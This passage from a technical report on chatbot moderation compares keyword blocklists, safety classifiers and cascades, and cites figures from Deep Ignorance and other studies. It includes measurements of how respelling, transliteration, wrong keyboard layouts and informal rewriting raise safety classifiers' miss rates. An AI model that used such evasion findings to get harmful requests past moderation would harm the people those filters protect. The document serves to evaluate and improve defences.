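| Russian in Latin letters | 8.1% | 13.1% |
| Typed with the wrong keyboard layout | 12.5% | 26.2% |
| Rewritten informally | 30.7% | 10.7% |

Putting a harmless request in capitals made the classifier about three times as likely to flag it, although a blocklist that ignores case would treat both versions the same. An operator could avoid most of these extra flags by converting every message to lowercase before classifying it. Requests in capitals would then have the error rates in the table's "small letters" row. Informal rewriting is harder to undo because it changes words as well as spelling.

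The researchers also ran 14 other classifiers on the same material. Twelve of the 15 classifiers missed a larger share of the altered requests than of the originals. The exceptions were three versions of Llama Guard, which missed a smaller share of the altered requests but flagged more harmless ones. For Llama Guard 4, misses fell from 38% to 16% while false alarms rose from 7% to 24%. The original set contained many more harmless requests than each altered set, so the false-alarm rates for the two aren't strictly comparable.

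An early version of the Russian classifier missed 67.5% of harmful requests typed with the wrong keyboard layout. The program that generated its training examples converted six letters differently from the one that generated the test. After the researchers corrected this mismatch and rebalanced the training examples, misses fell to 12.5%. In further rounds of training, reducing one kind of error on altered text repeatedly increased the other.

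The same issue complicates a result from Majhi and colleagues, who report that LightGBM kept an F1 of 0.948 on altered text, while Gemma-2B, a much larger model, fell from 0.974 to 0.687. LightGBM's high score seems to come more from training on altered spelling than from the type of classifier, because a version apparently trained only on ordinary spelling scores 0.35 on altered text elsewhere in the study.

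Recent language models are affected too. *SinoGlyphBench* (2026) tests 12 of them as moderators of Chinese text with altered characters. On average, their accuracy was 6.1 percentage points lower than on the original text. Leaving out any one model gives an average drop of between 5.6 and 6.9 points.

### Letting the list refer instead of block

A blocklist can pass suspicious messages to a classifier, which decides whether to block them. A false match then uses some computing time, but the user gets a refusal only if the classifier also makes a mistake. The operator can therefore use much looser matching rules, such as ignoring spaces, than would be acceptable in a filter that blocks by itself.

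Engineers call this arrangement a cascade. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces it to a 2001 program for finding objects in images that used a fast test to discard most of the image before slower tests examined the rest.

Majhi and colleagues show that performance can fall when a lightweight first stage's output is final. LightGBM alone had an F1 of 0.968 on their ordinary test set. When they put regular expressions in front of it that could classify a prompt on their own, F1 fell to 0.909. The expressions classified about 18% of the prompts, evidently some of them wrongly.

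### The *Deep Ignorance* list

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) gives the best figures for a broad list, though for filtering training data rather than chats. The filter was meant to keep a language model from learning certain biology that someone could misuse. Another language model extracted technical terms from 15,231 research papers, and 6,178 of those terms made the final list. The filter flagged any document containing two or more listed terms.

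| Test documents | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Existing labelled collection | 58.28% | 98.02% |
| The same, plus web pages labelled by a language model | 44.02% | 98.21% |

The list found nearly all the target documents, but more than half of the documents it flagged in the second test were harmless. This was partly because many listed terms, such as "bioinformatics", are ordinary scientific vocabulary.

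Both figures need careful interpretation. The researchers chose the extra web pages from those the blocklist had flagged. This lowers precision, because the harmless pages in the sample were ones that the list got wrong. These pages also provide little evidence about what the list misses, so the evidence for high recall comes mainly from papers similar to those that supplied the terms.

For some of their models, the researchers passed documents flagged by the blocklist to a classifier called ModernBERT. In the data for the last stage of training, the blocklist flagged 9.36% of documents. The classifier cleared almost half of these, so the filter removed only 4.96% of the total. Using the classifier throughout added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

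| Filter used throughout training | Score on target biology | Score on general knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.66% | 56.05% |
| List alone | 29.90% | 55.53% |
| List, then classifier | 30.50% | 57.37% |

The aim was a low score on the target biology and a high score on general knowledge. Adding the classifier kept the biology score nearly as low and may have raised the general knowledge score, though a two-point difference between individual models could be due to chance.

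A chatbot operator can copy the division of labour but shouldn't expect the same recall. A research paper on a subject contains many of its technical terms, so a filter can miss one and still find two others, but a chat message may contain only one. The published sample of listed terms includes "in situ hybridisation", a laboratory technique, in British spelling. If the list lacks the American spelling, an exact search misses "in situ hybridization". A one-line question could go unflagged as a result, though a long paper rarely would.

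### Ten thousand messages

Suppose a chatbot receives 10,000 messages, of which 100 are harmful, and its blocklist has 98% recall and 44% precision, as in the second *Deep Ignorance* test. The blocklist flags 98 of the harmful messages and misses two. Those 98 are 44% of everything it flags, so it flags about 223 messages in total (98 / 0.44), of which about 125 are harmless.

Now suppose a classifier flags 95% of harmful messages and 5% of harmless ones, whether or not they contain a listed term:

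| Design | Messages classified | Harmful messages blocked | Harmless messages blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| List alone | 0 | 98 | 125 |
| Classifier alone | 10,000 | 95 | 495 |
| List, then classifier | 223 | 93 | 6 |

The combination blocks slightly fewer harmful messages than either filter alone, because it blocks a message only when both filters flag it. But it wrongly blocks messages from only six people, compared with 125 or 495 for the individual filters.

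Precision depends on how common harmful messages are, so a figure from a test set may not hold for a chatbot. In the main body of training data, the *Deep Ignorance* list flagged 8.42% of documents. At that rate, it would flag 842 of the 10,000 messages. If 98 of those were harmful, 744 would be harmless and precision would be about 12%. Blocking on the list alone would then be hard to justify, but adding the classifier would reduce the 744 wrongful blocks to about 37.

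Even 37 may be too low. Harmless messages that contain listed terms are often about the same subjects as harmful ones, which makes them hard to classify. In a separate test, Oblakov and colleagues' classifier flagged 24.5% of harmless requests in the weapons category. At that rate, it would block 182 of the 744.

### What never reaches the classifier

A more serious problem is that the classifier can't correct the list's misses. Its main advantage is that it can recognise a harmful request that contains no listed term, but this design never passes it such requests.

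Suppose only 60 of the 100 harmful messages contain a listed term in any spelling. With 98% recall on those 60, the list passes 59 to the classifier, which blocks 56. The other 44 get through, compared with five if the classifier were used alone.

*Escalate or Close* (2026) measures this loss for requests to websites. Its main filter, Jev, a model that also appeared in the chatbot study described earlier, flagged 98% of recent attacks on its own. When rules first chose which requests to send to Jev, the combination flagged 73%. The rules sent Jev only 20% of harmless traffic, but they gave many attacks of one type a score of zero, the same as most harmless requests. Website attacks differ from chat messages, but the loss would occur in any cascade whose first stage misses some types of attack.

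Replacing the blocklist with a lightweight classifier doesn't necessarily help. In one of Majhi and colleagues' cascades, LightGBM forwarded only low-confidence cases to a better classifier. It classified 72% of the unfamiliar harmful requests as harmless with high confidence, so the better classifier never checked them.

The saving may not justify these losses. *Escalate or Close* gives Jev's price as \$25.59 per million requests. At that price, classifying all 10,000 messages would cost about 26 cents, and classifying only the 842 flagged ones about 2 cents, if the messages were of similar length. *Deep Ignorance* filtered a much larger collection, with over 400 million documents in its main training set. Filtering took 80 specialised processors about a day and a half, even though the list had already cleared most of the documents.

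A chatbot operator who can afford it should therefore run the classifier on every message. A broad blocklist can still help select messages for a second check by a slower model or a person.

### The case for exact lists

Some terms need to be blocked even though they aren't harmful in themselves. A classifier can't infer from the name "Brian Hood" that OpenAI had agreed to filter false statements about him. A company may also need to suppress a product's code name until launch, or a fixed phrase that its lawyers have ruled out. An exact list suits these cases because the operator wants to find particular words, whatever the message means.

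A blocklist is also easier to audit. When it blocks a message, the operator can see which entry matched and correct it. The classifier from Oblakov and colleagues returns "safe" or "unsafe" with no category or explanation. To correct a mistake, someone has to find or write suitable examples, retrain the model and test it again.

Retraining a classifier can be quick (LionGuard 2 takes less than two minutes), but it can undo earlier learning, while adding an entry to a blocklist leaves every existing match in place. When Majhi and colleagues trained Mamba-130M further on manipulative prompts, its F1 on toxic comments fell from 0.628 to 0.301. Because detectors need regular updates as people invent new spellings, Kang, Miao and colleagues (2026) designed a training method in *ContiGuard* to reduce such forgetting. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) adds that classifiers that write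 out their reasoning are especially laborious to update, since each policy change requires new worked explanations for the training data.

These advantages depend on knowing the matching rule, and the vendors in the earlier comparison document their rules only in part. An operator who doesn't know the rule has to test spellings one by one, much as with a classifier.

### The case against relying on them

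The main objection to blocklists is that they give false assurance. The daily count of blocked messages includes only what the list caught, so neither the count nor the length of the list shows that the chatbot is safe. A fall in the count could mean that users have stopped sending a term or that they now spell it differently, as Kaushik and Hasan observed on Roblox.

Blocklists also go out of date. *Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome* (2026), a study of abuse among fans of romance video games, found about 320 Chinese and 85 English toxic terms that standard word lists lacked. It proposes a weekly routine in which software collects new words that have become common, a language model assesses them in context, and a person reviews the candidates. This would keep a list more current, but a new term could still circulate for days before anyone added it.

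Adding more terms can also produce more false matches. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* cites earlier research showing that blocklists of sexual terms also removed harmless writing by sex educators and gay and transgender people. An operator who sees only the number of blocks could mistake these false matches for success.

Random checks are unlikely to find misses when misses are rare. In the first calculation above, the list passed 9,777 messages, including two harmful ones. A reviewer who read 300 of them at random would have a 6% chance of finding at least one of the two. Classifiers have the same problem, as LightGBM's confident mistakes show, so replacing the list with a classifier would not remove the need to look for misses.

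An operator can use collation to check for respelled terms more efficiently. The operator can rerun the search on messages the filter let through, using a looser rule, such as one that ignores spaces and accents, and have someone read only the new matches. The reviewer can then add real variants, such as "carpark", to the list without applying the looser rule to everyone's messages. The operator would still need a classifier or a person to find harmful requests that contain no listed term in any spelling.
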